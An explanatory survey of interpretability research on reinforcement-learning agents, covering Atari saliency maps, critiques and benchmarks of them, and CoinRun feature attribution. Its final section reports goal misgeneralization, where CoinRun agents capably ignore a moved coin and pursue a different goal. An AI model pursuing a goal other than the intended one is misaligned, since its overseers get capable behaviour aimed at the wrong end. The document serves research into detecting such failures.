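# Interpreting reinforcement learning agents, from Atari saliency maps to maze policies, 2018–2023

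## Saliency maps for Atari agents, 2018

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a program, called the agent, to collect more reward. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets back a number, the reward. In a video game, the observation is the picture on the screen, the actions are joystick moves and the reward usually follows the score. The agent is now normally a neural network, and watching it play well does not explain how it chooses its actions. Between 2018 and 2023, several groups of researchers tried to find out what such networks respond to and what goals they pursue.

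Many of these agents have a policy, or actor, which turns an observation into a probability for each possible action, and a value function, or critic, which estimates future reward from the present situation, usually giving less weight to more distant rewards. Training uses the critic's estimate as a baseline, making an action more probable if it brings more reward than predicted and less probable if it brings less. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C, a widely used version of this actor-critic design in which the policy and value function share every layer of a single network except the last.

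The network is convolutional, so its layers slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. Each number in the grid is an activation, the output of one unit for the given input. Later layers apply their filters to the channels of earlier ones. The Atari agents in this section have four convolutional layers with 32 channels each, which reduce an 80-by-80 image to 32 grids of 5 by 5. Those activations go into an LSTM, a layer with a memory that carries information from frame to frame. The last layer produces one number for the value and one for each action. The action numbers are called logits, and a softmax function converts them to probabilities.

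Watching the agent play does not reveal what drives these outputs. An agent whose paddle always meets the ball may be relying on the ball's position, or on another object that happens to move with it. Both produce the same play in the training game, and the play differs only if someone changes the game.

### From gradients to blurring

One of the two main ways researchers looked inside game-playing networks before 2018 came from image classification. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the derivative of a classifier's output with respect to each pixel to highlight the parts of an image that mattered for a class. A heat map showing how much each region of the input affects a chosen output is called a saliency map, and the derivative version is called Jacobian saliency. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for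 Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied Jacobian saliency to a network playing Enduro, an Atari racing game. The network separately estimated how good a situation was and how much the choice of action mattered in it. The map for the first estimate highlighted the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and the score. The map for the second lit up when a car was immediately ahead.

The other tool was the t-SNE plot, which lays out high-dimensional data on a plane so that similar items land near each other. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, recorded the 512 activations of an agent's last hidden layer in 120,000 game states and plotted the states this way. They coloured the points by hand-made features, such as the player's position or the number of lives left, and used the clusters and the agent's movements between them to work out the stages of its strategy.

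In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) found problems with both t-SNE plots and Jacobian saliency maps. A t-SNE plot groups whole game states, so it gives little idea of which part of the screen mattered for a particular decision, and readers need some knowledge of machine learning to understand it. Jacobian maps highlight individual pixels, but the researchers found them generally poor. They reasoned that a derivative picks out whichever tiny change in the pixels would most affect the output, even if that change resembles nothing that could happen in the game.

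So Greydanus and colleagues altered the image in a controlled way and measured the effect, an approach known as perturbation saliency. This also had a precedent in image classification. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) had covered parts of an image with a grey square and observed how the classifier's output changed. But a grey square adds its own colour and edges, which might, in the example Greydanus and colleagues give, make a classifier more confident that the image shows an elephant. They used a blur instead, which removes detail and adds much less. Their procedure for one frame is as follows.

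1. Make a blurred copy A of the current frame I, using a Gaussian filter with a width of 3 pixels.
2. Pick a point (i, j) and build a mask M around it, a round Gaussian bump with a variance of 25, which is a standard deviation of 5 pixels.
3. Mix the two images pixel by pixel: Φ = I × (1 − M) + A × M. Near the point the blurred copy dominates, and far from it the original frame survives.
4. Run the network on the mixed frame, with all earlier frames left as they were, and compute S = ½‖logits − logits after blurring‖².
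5. Repeat at every fifth pixel in both directions, enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the screen and lay it over the game as a colour.

Suppose a game has three actions and the logits for some frame are (2.0, 0.5, −1.0). Blurring the ball changes them to (1.2, 0.9, −1.0). The differences are 0.8, −0.4 and 0, their squares sum to 0.80, and S is half of that, 0.40. The probability of the first action drops from about 79% to 54%. The critic's map uses the same formula with the value in place of the logits, S = ½(value − value after blurring)². The actor's map is blue and the critic's is red.

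Greydanus and colleagues relate their score to the gradient methods it replaced, because the difference between the two sets of logits approximates a derivative in one fixed direction, from the sharp frame towards the locally blurred one. They hypothesized that restricting the derivative to this direction made the maps readable.

Because the score squares the changes in the logits, a bright patch does not show whether the object there made an action more or less likely. The method uses logits because they gave sharper maps, but this means the score can be high even when the action probabilities do not change. If a blur raised all three logits in the example by 0.5, S would be 0.375, almost as high as before, yet the probabilities would stay the same because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The method also requires 256 extra runs of the network for an 80-by-80 frame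 sampled at every fifth pixel. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2018) criticized the method for this in *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents*, where they proposed an agent with a built-in map.

### A test with a planted cue

A saliency map can look sensible and still be wrong about the network, so Greydanus and colleagues built a test case where they knew beforehand what information the agents could use. They took a strong "expert" agent and encoded its most probable action in each frame as a pattern of bright and dark "hint pixels" along the top of the screen. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's choices from these frames, which an agent could do by reading the hint pixels and ignoring the game. They trained control agents the same way but gave the hint pixels random values, so these agents could rely only on the game itself.

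The researchers stopped training after three million frames, by which time every agent scored at or above the human baseline. They could not tell the overfit agents from the controls by watching them play, but they could by using saliency maps in all three games they tried (Pong, SpaceInvaders and Breakout), because the overfit agents' maps highlighted the hint pixels.

The hint-pixel test is the best evidence in the paper that the saliency maps show what an agent relies on. In the 2017 workshop version, Greydanus and colleagues called the test "a more controlled setting" and the example "contrived", which is fair. The hint pixels sat in a fixed place, away from the moving objects, and fully revealed the answer. Finding such a cue is easier than working out which of several moving objects an agent depends on, or how. Greydanus and colleagues also compared the two sets of maps by eye, without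 measuring how much they differed. They inferred which agent relied on the hints from how they had trained the agents. Scrambling the hints after training and seeing the overfit agent's score collapse would have confirmed that it relied on them, but they report no such test.

To test whether other people could use the maps, the researchers showed 31 students at Oregon State University clips of an overfit agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first as plain video and then with the saliency maps added. The students answered multiple-choice questions after each pair of clips. One question was which agent had the more robust strategy. After the plain video, 35.5% correctly chose the control agent and 48.4% chose the overfit one. After seeing the maps, 58.1% chose the control agent and 25.8% the overfit one. The share who could not tell stayed at 16.1%.

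The number of students who answered correctly rose from 11 to 18 out of 31, a useful gain, but 13 still failed to pick the control agent even with the saliency maps on screen. All the students had seen the plain clips first, so some of the improvement could come from a second viewing. The maps were probably the main cause, since students who switched generally explained in their free-text answers that the overfit agent was looking mainly at "the green dots".

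The students also said what they thought each agent mostly used to make its decisions. For the overfit agent, 67.7% named the ball after watching the plain video, and the same share named the hint pixels after seeing the saliency maps. For the control agent, the share naming the ball fell from 41.9% to 32.3% with the maps. Greydanus and colleagues attributed this drop to the maps highlighting the paddle and the wall of bricks as well as the ball. The maps therefore helped students notice that the overfit agent relied on the hint pixels, but arguably complicated their picture of the control agent.

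### Reading the strong agents

The rest of the study covers agents with nothing deliberately planted in them. The authors trained A3C agents on Pong, SpaceInvaders and Breakout for 40 million frames each, after which the agents played well above human baselines. They then made saliency videos of three episodes and looked for strategies. The strategies they report are interpretations, with no known answers to check them against.

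The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. While the ball approached, the saliency maps highlighted the area around the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. After the shot, they highlighted only the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works because the ball and the opponent behave deterministically, and that it had overfit to this particular opponent. They had previously thought, from watching plain video, that the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high.

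A dark patch around the ball is weak evidence that the agent follows a memorised routine. The blur affects only the newest frame, and the LSTM still carries information from earlier frames about the ball's position and speed, so an agent that tracks the ball well from memory could also produce a low score there. Nudging the ball in mid-rally could distinguish the two explanations. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey et al., 2019) surveyed the claims that researchers had drawn from saliency maps and listed this one among those that no experiment had followed up.

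Later work on other Pong agents did find a dependence on the opponent, though of a different kind. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents that choose actions using a readable decision tree, and noticed that one of them relied on the distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the opponent's paddle follows the ball with only a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 99.6%. They then made the opponent invisible while leaving it in play, and ordinary convolutional agents, which had mastered the normal game, dropped to roughly the level of random play.

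The saliency maps of those convolutional agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected, and did not reveal the shortcut the agents were using. The 2018 Pong agent's map had looked odd, which led to an untested explanation that the agent had memorised its moves. That agent may not have used the same shortcut, since it came from a different training run and algorithm, and its map was also dark at the opponent's paddle. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, cite the Pong case in support of the view that such maps identify the decisive regions of the screen without explaining the agent's reasoning. They also altered other Atari games, mostly by making them easier. Human players improved on 13 of 15 altered games, while IMPALA, the most robust of the convolutional agents, lost more than half its score on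 10 of them.

In SpaceInvaders, the maps suggested that the agent aimed at individual aliens rather than spraying shots at dense clusters. The actor's map highlighted one alien, the agent later shot at it, and the critic's map highlighted the same alien just before the points arrived. Both maps also tended to be bright above the agent's ship, which the authors thought might have to do with cover from enemy fire or a clear line of shot. The targeting interpretation can at least be tested, because the agent might not have shot at the highlighted alien. But the authors picked the example by eye, and they don't report how often a highlighted alien became the next target.

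They also ran the method on agents saved every ten million training frames. In Breakout, the early maps were diffuse. Later, the actor's maps centred on the ball and paddle, and the critic's on the upper left corner of the wall. In SpaceInvaders, the maps of half-trained agents centred on the shield in front of the ship, and these agents seemed to fire upward without aiming.

This use of saliency has since become more quantitative. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) added up the saliency on each object in a fixed set of frames and tracked the totals through training, with ten agents for each of four learning algorithms. In Breakout, saliency shifted early from the bricks and the score display to the ball and paddle under all four algorithms, before the agents' scores rose noticeably. By the end of training,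 the bricks had about 60% of the total in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn the values of actions and have no separate actor, but about 20% in agents trained with the two actor-critic algorithms. This difference predicted how the agents would respond when Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents' scores collapsed, while the actor-critic agents' scores held up. Recolouring the wall or altering the score display did not hurt any of the agents' scores. The study mainly used a different saliency method, but perturbation maps also showed the heavy weight on bricks.

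Greydanus and colleagues also used the maps for debugging, on three games where their agents never reached human level. In MsPacman, the player clears dots from a maze while ghosts give chase. The maps of several partly trained agents followed the corridors, whose appearance changes as the dots disappear, but were dark at the ghosts and at Pac-Man. The researchers interpreted the corridors as a stand-in for the player's position. Because the maps were dark at the ghosts, they examined the reward and noticed that being caught earned zero rather than a penalty. In Frostbite, where the player leaps between ice floes, the map was bright at the goal at the top of the screen and dark at the next floe. In Enduro, it was bright on the distant mountains and dark at the car the agent needed to avoid. None of this proves why the agents played badly, and the researchers did not test their suspicion by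 retraining the MsPacman agent with a penalty. But even a wrong guess is useful in debugging if it leads someone to check the reward function, so misreading a map seems to matter less there than when explaining why an agent succeeds.

The interpretation of the Breakout agent later drew the most scrutiny. Strong Breakout agents dig a tunnel through one side of the brick wall so that the ball gets behind it and bounces between the bricks and the ceiling, scoring quickly. The researchers expected likely tunnel sites to be salient from early in the game. Instead, the critic's saliency map showed fairly little at first. Twenty frames later it lit up at the far left of the wall and stayed lit for the next 70 frames. They described the agent as entering and leaving a "tunneling mode" within a single frame.

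Greydanus and colleagues also tested when the agent's memory mattered, by shrinking the LSTM's stored state by 1% and measuring the change in the policy. In Pong and Breakout, the effect peaked immediately before the ball touched the paddle, while the pattern in SpaceInvaders was less clear. They pointed out that the policy might be most sensitive to *any* disturbance at that moment, not just to a change in memory, and called the result preliminary. The same doubt applies to the tunnel reading, which compares a faint saliency map with a bright one twenty frames later. If the critic's estimate had become more sensitive to disturbances in general, that could produce some of the contrast without anything resembling a mode. The reading was not tested until later experiments altered the wall itself.

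## Tests of what saliency maps show, 2019–2021

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Akanksha Atrey, Kaleigh Clary and David Jensen questioned many interpretations of saliency maps, including the tunnel reading. They argued that researchers were drawing conclusions about objects in a game from experiments on pixels. Breakout draws each frame from an underlying state, which includes the ball's position and the remaining bricks. Blurring a patch of the frame doesn't change that state, and it usually produces an image the game could never draw. The network wasn't trained on such images, so its response to them may reveal little about how it plays.

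The observer then has to infer an explanation from the heat map. A bright patch means only that blurring that part of the image changed the network's outputs, and many different learned rules could have that effect. Someone who sees a bright patch over a gap in the wall, and later sees the ball go through the gap, may conclude that the agent was aiming even if it was following a different rule.

Atrey and colleagues sorted changes to a frame by what they alter. A distortion, such as a blur, changes only the pixels. A semantics-preserving change alters the game state but keeps the concept under study, as when a Breakout board is mirrored and still contains a tunnel. A "fat-hand" change alters the state and accidentally alters the concept too, which can happen when an experimenter teleports the player somewhere new. The researchers recommended semantics-preserving changes for testing explanations.

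They also surveyed how researchers had been using the maps, collecting 46 claims from 11 papers in a pool of 90. In all 46, researchers treated bright regions as the agent's focus, and in 40 (87%) they also proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence. For one of these, researchers added a pellet next to a Pac-Man agent's usual route. The agent went past without eating it, which supported their suspicion that it had memorised the route. Eight of the untested claims came from Greydanus and colleagues. The survey did not count their test with planted hint pixels.

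Some claims were hard to test. Zahavy and colleagues had written that an agent playing Seaquest, a submarine game, noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues could not see what observation would prove this false.

### Changing the game instead of the picture

They addressed this by writing each claim in the form "X is salient, so the agent has learned R, resulting in behaviour B." The claim about the tunnel becomes "the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, resulting in it steering the ball there." If this is right, moving the tunnel should move the bright patch and the agent's shots with it.

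Testing this requires a game that researchers can edit. *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) described rewritten versions of Breakout, Space Invaders and Amidar (a game much like Pac-Man) that let a researcher pause play, change the state and resume. Atrey and colleagues used the rewritten Breakout and Amidar to test agents trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C. For each altered state, they made blur maps, Jacobian maps and object saliency maps, which are made by masking a whole object at a time.

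In Breakout, they started from a frame whose saliency map had a bright patch on the tunnel and slid the brick pattern sideways. The tunnel became less salient as it moved left and more salient as it moved right. They tried again with the ball and paddle moved to the far left, then mirrored the bricks alone, and then mirrored the entire board. The bright patch did not keep its shape and strength under either reflection. They concluded that the saliency depended heavily on where the tunnel was.

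Mirroring the whole board is the clearest of these tests, because the ball, paddle and tunnel keep their positions relative to each other. The result counts against the idea that the agent had a general concept of a tunnel. The agent may still have aimed at a tunnel in the usual place, since an agent that always breaks through on one side would probably learn little about the other. This case study also measured only saliency, not where the agent sent the ball.

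Tosch and colleagues had measured that on an agent trained with another algorithm, PPO. For each brick in the wall, they removed every other brick in its column, leaving a tunnel one brick short, and timed how long the agent took to hit the last one. The agent quickly hit the bricks in one column near the centre, was somewhat slower with the next column and a few bricks at the upper left, and took about equally long to hit each of the rest. It seemed to send the ball to the same places whatever the board looked like. It also played well when they launched the ball at angles it had probably never seen in training, so it had not just memorised a sequence of moves.

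In Amidar, the score display was often as bright as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues suggested that the agent might be using the score as a guide to where it was in its route. They tried four changes to the display:

- resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number at similar intervals
- freezing it for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down

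The agent's rewards fell by differing amounts, usually because it died early, while the saliency of the score stayed close to normal. The correlation between changes in reward and in object saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, so even the strongest explained less than 8% of the variation. The paper's main text calls all but one of these correlations insignificant, but its appendix gives very small p-values for three of the four. This discrepancy matters little, because with about 1,000 time steps even a weak correlation can be statistically significant. For blur maps, the correlations were between −0.10 and −0.02.

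This result partly supports saliency maps. The map suggested that the score display mattered to the agent, and altering the display did harm its play. But the map did not show how the agent used the score or which changes would hurt its play.

The last case study concerned Amidar's enemies, which seemed brighter in the saliency maps when they were close to the player. This suggested that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the object maps showed no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance and its saliency. When the researchers moved enemies nearer or farther away, the correlations were close to zero, between −0.063 and 0.039. The blur maps supported the original impression slightly more. In ordinary play, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when closer, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32, but after the researchers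 moved the enemies, only one still showed a small detectable effect.

Distance may have mattered so little because Amidar's enemies move in fixed loops, so an agent can survive by learning a safe route without tracking them. Tosch and colleagues made the enemies move in other ways, such as at random or by chasing the player. When they also started the enemies close to the player and disabled the jump button, which lets the player pass enemies, the agent died quickly under every pattern except the one it had trained on. They took this as a sign that agents had memorised the enemies' paths more than they had learned to avoid the enemies.

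### How far the critique reaches

None of these experiments used the 2018 agents, which had an LSTM. The A2C agents were feed-forward and had no memory beyond the frames in their current input. Atrey and colleagues said their method would work poorly for repeated changes to an agent with memory, because the agent could memorise. The 2018 readings of the Pong "kill shot" and the targeting in Space Invaders therefore remain untested, and the tunnel result comes from a different agent.

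The three case studies also don't show how often such readings are wrong, because the researchers picked them after watching for unusual, interesting or popular behaviour and described their choice of agent as arbitrary. The experiments do undermine the inference from "this region is bright" to "the agent has learned this concept". In each case the inference looked reasonable, but the saliency did not behave as it should have if the explanation were true.

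Atrey and colleagues still recommended saliency maps as an exploratory tool, a source of ideas to test by other means. In Amidar, for example, few people would think to alter the score display unless a map had highlighted it, and altering it showed that the agent did depend on it. Testing an idea doesn't always require an intervention, since the object maps from ordinary play were enough to cast doubt on the enemy-distance hypothesis.

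### Better maps and better measures

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) tried to improve the maps in *Explain Your Move*. They objected that the 2018 formula adds up changes to every action, when the question is usually why the agent chose a specific one. In one of their chess examples, the chess engine Stockfish traps two black pieces with a bishop move. White's queen has no part in the tactic, but the older methods mark it as important because removing it makes White's whole position worse.

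SARFA combines two quantities, specificity and relevance. Specificity, Δp, is the drop in the chosen action's softmax probability when a feature is removed or blurred. Relevance, K, measures how little the change affects the relative probabilities of the other actions. SARFA rescales those probabilities to sum to one, then computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence D of the distribution after the change from the one before it. This divergence is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Relevance is then K = 1/(1 + D), and the saliency is the harmonic mean S = 2KΔp/(K + Δp), which is low if either quantity is low.

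In the earlier example, blurring the ball changed three logits from (2.0, 0.5, −1.0) to (1.2, 0.9, −1.0). Δp is about 0.25 and K about 0.99, so S is 0.39. If the blur instead raised all three logits equally, Δp and S would both be zero, although the 2018 formula can give that change a high score.

Puri and colleagues tested the maps on forty club-level chess players solving puzzles. The players solved 56.67% with no map, 72.41% with SARFA maps and 40.84% with maps scored by the 2018 formula, so a map can be worse than none. But the experiment measured how useful the maps were as hints, and a map that marks the pieces involved in the winning move helps a player find that move whether or not it reflects how the engine found it. Puri and colleagues acknowledged that removing pieces one at a time misses combinations, and that their maps cannot show when an empty square is important.

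*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five methods, including the 2018 blur method and SARFA, without human evaluators. The tests used DQN agents playing Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, with 1,000 states from each game.

In one test, Huber and colleagues replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, one layer at a time, starting from the output. A map that reflects what the agent learned should change a great deal. The blur method's maps changed comparatively little when the output layer was random, even though that layer has the most direct influence on the decision. To find the cause, Huber and colleagues covered patches with black circles instead of blurring them, which made hardly any difference. Scoring only the chosen action, however, made the maps depend much more on the learned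 weights. The weakness was therefore more in the scoring formula than in the blur, which supports Puri and colleagues' complaint. The agents were DQNs, whose outputs mix the value of the situation with the value of each action, so the effect could be smaller in the actor-critic agents for which Greydanus and colleagues designed the method.

In their other test, Huber and colleagues began with a fully covered frame and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, starting with the brightest on the saliency map. If the map is faithful, the agent's preference for its original action should return quickly. They measured both that action's estimated value and its advantage, meaning how much better it is than the alternatives.

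No method was best overall. With black as the covering, SARFA was best at finding what mattered for the advantage, scoring 1.70 on Pac-Man, against 0.15 for the blur method and 0.06 for random maps. Occlusion, which covers squares of the image, generally did well at finding what mattered for the value. The inspected SARFA maps never marked the game score as relevant, while the other methods regularly did, plausibly because the score reflects how the game is going but is little help in choosing the next move.

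When the tests covered parts of the image with randomly coloured pixels instead of black, random saliency maps did better than every method at identifying what mattered for the advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders. Changing how SARFA and occlusion altered the image improved their results with random colours but lowered their results with black to around the level of random maps. This supports much of the concern about unnatural images. Each map shows how sensitive the agent is to one kind of change to the image, and a different kind of change can produce a different map.

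More recent benchmarks have not settled the matter. Zuo, Khan and colleagues, in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2025), kept the parts of a frame that a map marked as important, replaced the rest with background, and checked whether the agent still chose the same action. With the 2018 blur maps, the agent chose the same action in 16.9% of Super Mario Bros. frames, 27% to 46% in three Atari games, and 92.7% in a driving simulation. SARFA's results were similar. With VisionMask, Zuo and colleagues' own method, the agent chose the same action in 87.8% to 99.6% of frames across the six environments. But they had trained VisionMask to produce masks that lead the agent to its original action, so it had a large advantage on this test. Such a mask could also lead to the original action without marking what the agent relied on in the full frame.

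### Later experiments on altered games

The clearest later evidence comes from changing the game. Hiding the opponent's paddle made the performance of Delfosse and colleagues' Pong agents collapse, but this changes only the picture, so it is open to the same objection as blurring. They also built a version called LazyEnemy, which changes the game state by making the opponent stand still after returning the ball, while leaving it visible. The agents played worse there too. Delfosse and colleagues then removed the opponent from the list of objects available to their readable decision-tree agents. These agents could play both normal Pong and the version with the invisible opponent, which confirms that the game doesn't require the shortcut.

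Blüml and colleagues extended this approach to more than 224 variations of 33 Atari games, which they made by editing a game's memory while it runs. Making a game easier is a fairer test than making it harder, because a lower score on a harder game could be due to the added difficulty. In Freeway, for example, where a chicken crosses a busy road, one variation stops all the cars. They also tested agents that receive a list of objects and positions instead of raw pixels. New colours largely didn't affect these agents, but most still lost a lot of their score when the gameplay changed, so the problem isn't confined to how networks process images.

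If an agent scores worse on an easier version of a game, that is good evidence that it learned something narrower than the task. The drop is weaker evidence of what the agent learned, particularly when the change alters many things at once, as stopping every car does. Freezing one paddle alters almost nothing else, so its effect is easier to interpret. Saliency maps can help researchers choose a narrow change like this, as in Beylier and colleagues' test with recoloured Breakout bricks.

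## Reading the CoinRun agent, and moving its coin, 2020–2022

Breakout starts from the same wall of bricks every time, so an agent can score well with a routine that works only on that wall. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a side-scrolling platform game that rules out most such routines. The player starts at the far left of a level and has to get past saws, enemies and pits to a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only reward, and hitting an obstacle ends the level.

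CoinRun builds each level at random from a number called a seed, a technique known as procedural generation. There are about four billion seeds, so Cobbe and colleagues could train agents on one set of levels and test them on others. Even after training on 16,000 levels, agents with a small convolutional network did noticeably worse on new ones. Both sets of levels came from the same generator, which always put the coin at the far right. A good test score therefore showed that an agent could cope with new layouts, but not what it would do if the coin were somewhere else.

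In 2020, Jacob Hilton, Nick Cammarata, Shan Carter, Gabriel Goh and Chris Olah trained a CoinRun agent that they hoped would be easy to interpret. Its network had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, and no memory. It took a single 64-by-64 image, with two grey squares in one corner that encoded the player's speed, and output a value and nine action logits. After about two billion steps of training with PPO, an actor-critic algorithm, the agent finished more than 99% of levels. Since the coin is the only reward and always worth the same, the critic's value is roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level, reduced slightly for each step it will take.

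### From hidden activations to "good news"

Hilton and colleagues measured how much each activation in a hidden layer contributed to the agent's value estimate, whereas the Atari studies had scored patches of the screen. They mainly used the third convolutional layer because they found the others much harder to interpret.

If A(x) is that layer's activations on a frame x, and F is the rest of the network, then the value is V(x) = F(A(x)). A simple attribution multiplies each activation by the derivative of F with respect to it. But the derivative only describes how F behaves near the current activations. For example, the value might rise by 1 as an activation goes from 0 to 1, then level off. At an activation of 2, the derivative is zero, so the attribution is zero, even though the activation has added 1 to the value.

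Hilton and colleagues used integrated gradients, which avoids this by averaging the derivative along a straight path from zero to the actual activations:

attribution(x) = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. In the example, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives the correct contribution of 1. The attributions for a frame add up to V(x) − F(0), where F(0) is what the network would output if the whole layer were set to zero. The researchers approximated the integral using ten points along the path. They called positive attributions "good news" and negative ones "bad news".

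This gives a separate number for each of the layer's 32 channels at each position, which is too many to read. Hilton and colleagues therefore put the attributions from a few thousand frames in a table, with a row for each position in each frame and a column for each channel. They then applied non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a table by multiplying two smaller tables that contain no negative numbers. Each row becomes a sum of a few recurring patterns. Because attributions can be negative, the researchers put the positive and negative parts in separate rows. Each pattern, or feature, is a weighted mix of channels, though here nearly all the weight usually fell on one channel. Factorizing the activations would also have produced features, but many might have had little effect on the value.

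To name the features, the researchers first tried generating images that would activate each one strongly, a method that works on image classifiers, but they got only clouds of colour. They suspected that the network recognised objects from small arrangements of pixels, so they searched real game frames for the patches that activated each feature most, and labelled the features by hand. One seemed to detect buzzsaws, another coins, and others moving enemies. These labels simplify what the features do. The coin feature, for example, also responded to one of the grey squares when the agent was running right at full speed.

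The finished interface replayed an episode with the features marked in different colours, alongside the value and the action probabilities.

### Failures, a false coin and edited weights

Hilton and colleagues used the interface to work out why the agent occasionally failed. In one level, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw and hid it while the agent was in mid-air. The agent had no memory and could use only the current frame, so it drifted too far right. The buzzsaw came back into view too late for the agent to avoid it. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers picked the example and did not replay the level without the enemy.

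They also looked for moments when the outcome was much better or worse than the critic had predicted. At one of these, the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step. The interface attributed the jump to the coin feature, which was responding to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background. The shape happened to be next to a wall, as the real coin always was. Hilton and colleagues called this a hallucination, though it was too brief to affect what the agent did.

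Their main check was to edit the network's weights. If v is the list of 32 channel weights that defines the buzzsaw feature, the matrix P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖² removes the part of any set of activations that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. They built P into the next layer's filters so that the feature could no longer affect that layer. Since v was nearly a single channel, the edit in effect disconnected that channel.

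Over 10,000 levels, the share the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its losses to enemies barely changed. Removing the feature for left-moving enemies raised losses to those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%. Losses to right-moving enemies also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%, perhaps because enemies can turn around. These results are stronger evidence than a coloured patch on a frame, because the researchers predicted a specific failure and then caused it. They found the features through the critic, but the extra collisions show that the actor used them too.

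Editing the weights made the agent only partly blind to buzzsaws. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible instead, the agent lost 32.20% of levels to them. The edit therefore produced about 39% of the increase in buzzsaw losses that full blindness would cause, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Repeating the procedure raised this share to about 50% at most before the agent's other abilities suffered.

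### The diversity hypothesis

The interpretable features in the third layer represented objects, and CoinRun randomizes how objects are arranged. The objects' appearance and the game's rules hardly vary, and features at those levels were hard to interpret. This led Hilton and colleagues to the diversity hypothesis, which says that a network usually develops interpretable features at a given level, such as that of objects, if, and only if, its training varies enough at that level. They reasoned that a network trained on a few situations can succeed by memorizing details that mean nothing to a person. With more variety, it needs features that work generally, which people are more likely to recognize. They expected variety to produce such features often but not always, because a feature must also be useful for the task.

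To test the idea, they trained networks on seven different numbers of levels, with two networks for each number. Two researchers then judged how many of each network's features were interpretable, based on whether a feature consistently responded to the same objects and whether its effect on the value made sense.

| Training levels | New levels completed, average | Features rated interpretable, range of four ratings |
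|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 3.75–52.5% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 6.25–22.5% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 10–21.25% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 23.75–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 53.75–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 70–96.25% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of their training levels. The network trained on only 100 levels had a value estimate that rose smoothly through an episode, as if it had memorised how many steps were left. Its features often focused on irrelevant background objects.

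The trend is clear, but the ratings are rough, and Hilton and colleagues acknowledged that they were subjective. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other rated 8.75%. The raters were not told how many training levels each network had seen, but could partly guess from how smooth the value curve was. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which could bias the result. Hilton and colleagues called the results illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

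Later evidence is indirect. A summary of a University of Cape Town master's thesis, *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, describes a network based on the same five-layer design. It learned Heist, a maze game with three coloured keys and a gem, on an unlimited supply of levels. In its later convolutional layers, the same channels responded to every key and to the gem, at different strengths, instead of a separate channel responding to each object. So varied levels may not be enough to produce the tidy features found in CoinRun. But the thesis did not test the hypothesis, because it did not compare this network with others trained on fewer levels.

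### Moving the coin

CoinRun's levels varied, but the coin was always at the end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 ordinary levels of a newer version of the game, then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over gaps, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

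The researchers called this goal misgeneralization. In situations that differ systematically from training (out-of-distribution situations), the agent still acts capably but appears to pursue a different goal, and so earns little reward. In a capability failure, the agent instead dies, gets stuck or otherwise stops acting sensibly.

Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path through the game, τ. The first is that the agent is pursuing some goal R. Under this explanation, the path has probability p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals, where η(R) is the prior probability of R. The second is that the agent has no goal and is following some fixed rule for reacting to what it observes. The matching sum over such rules is p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralization requires low reward and, on average, a higher p_agt than p_dev.

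Langosco and colleagues tried this definition in a small grid world. Paths that led to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, while paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route had a 6.7% probability. The researchers wrote the rules that produced these paths, so the result shows that the definition can separate two clear cases but doesn't show that it works on trained networks. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. The claim that the CoinRun agent had a different goal rests on its behaviour.

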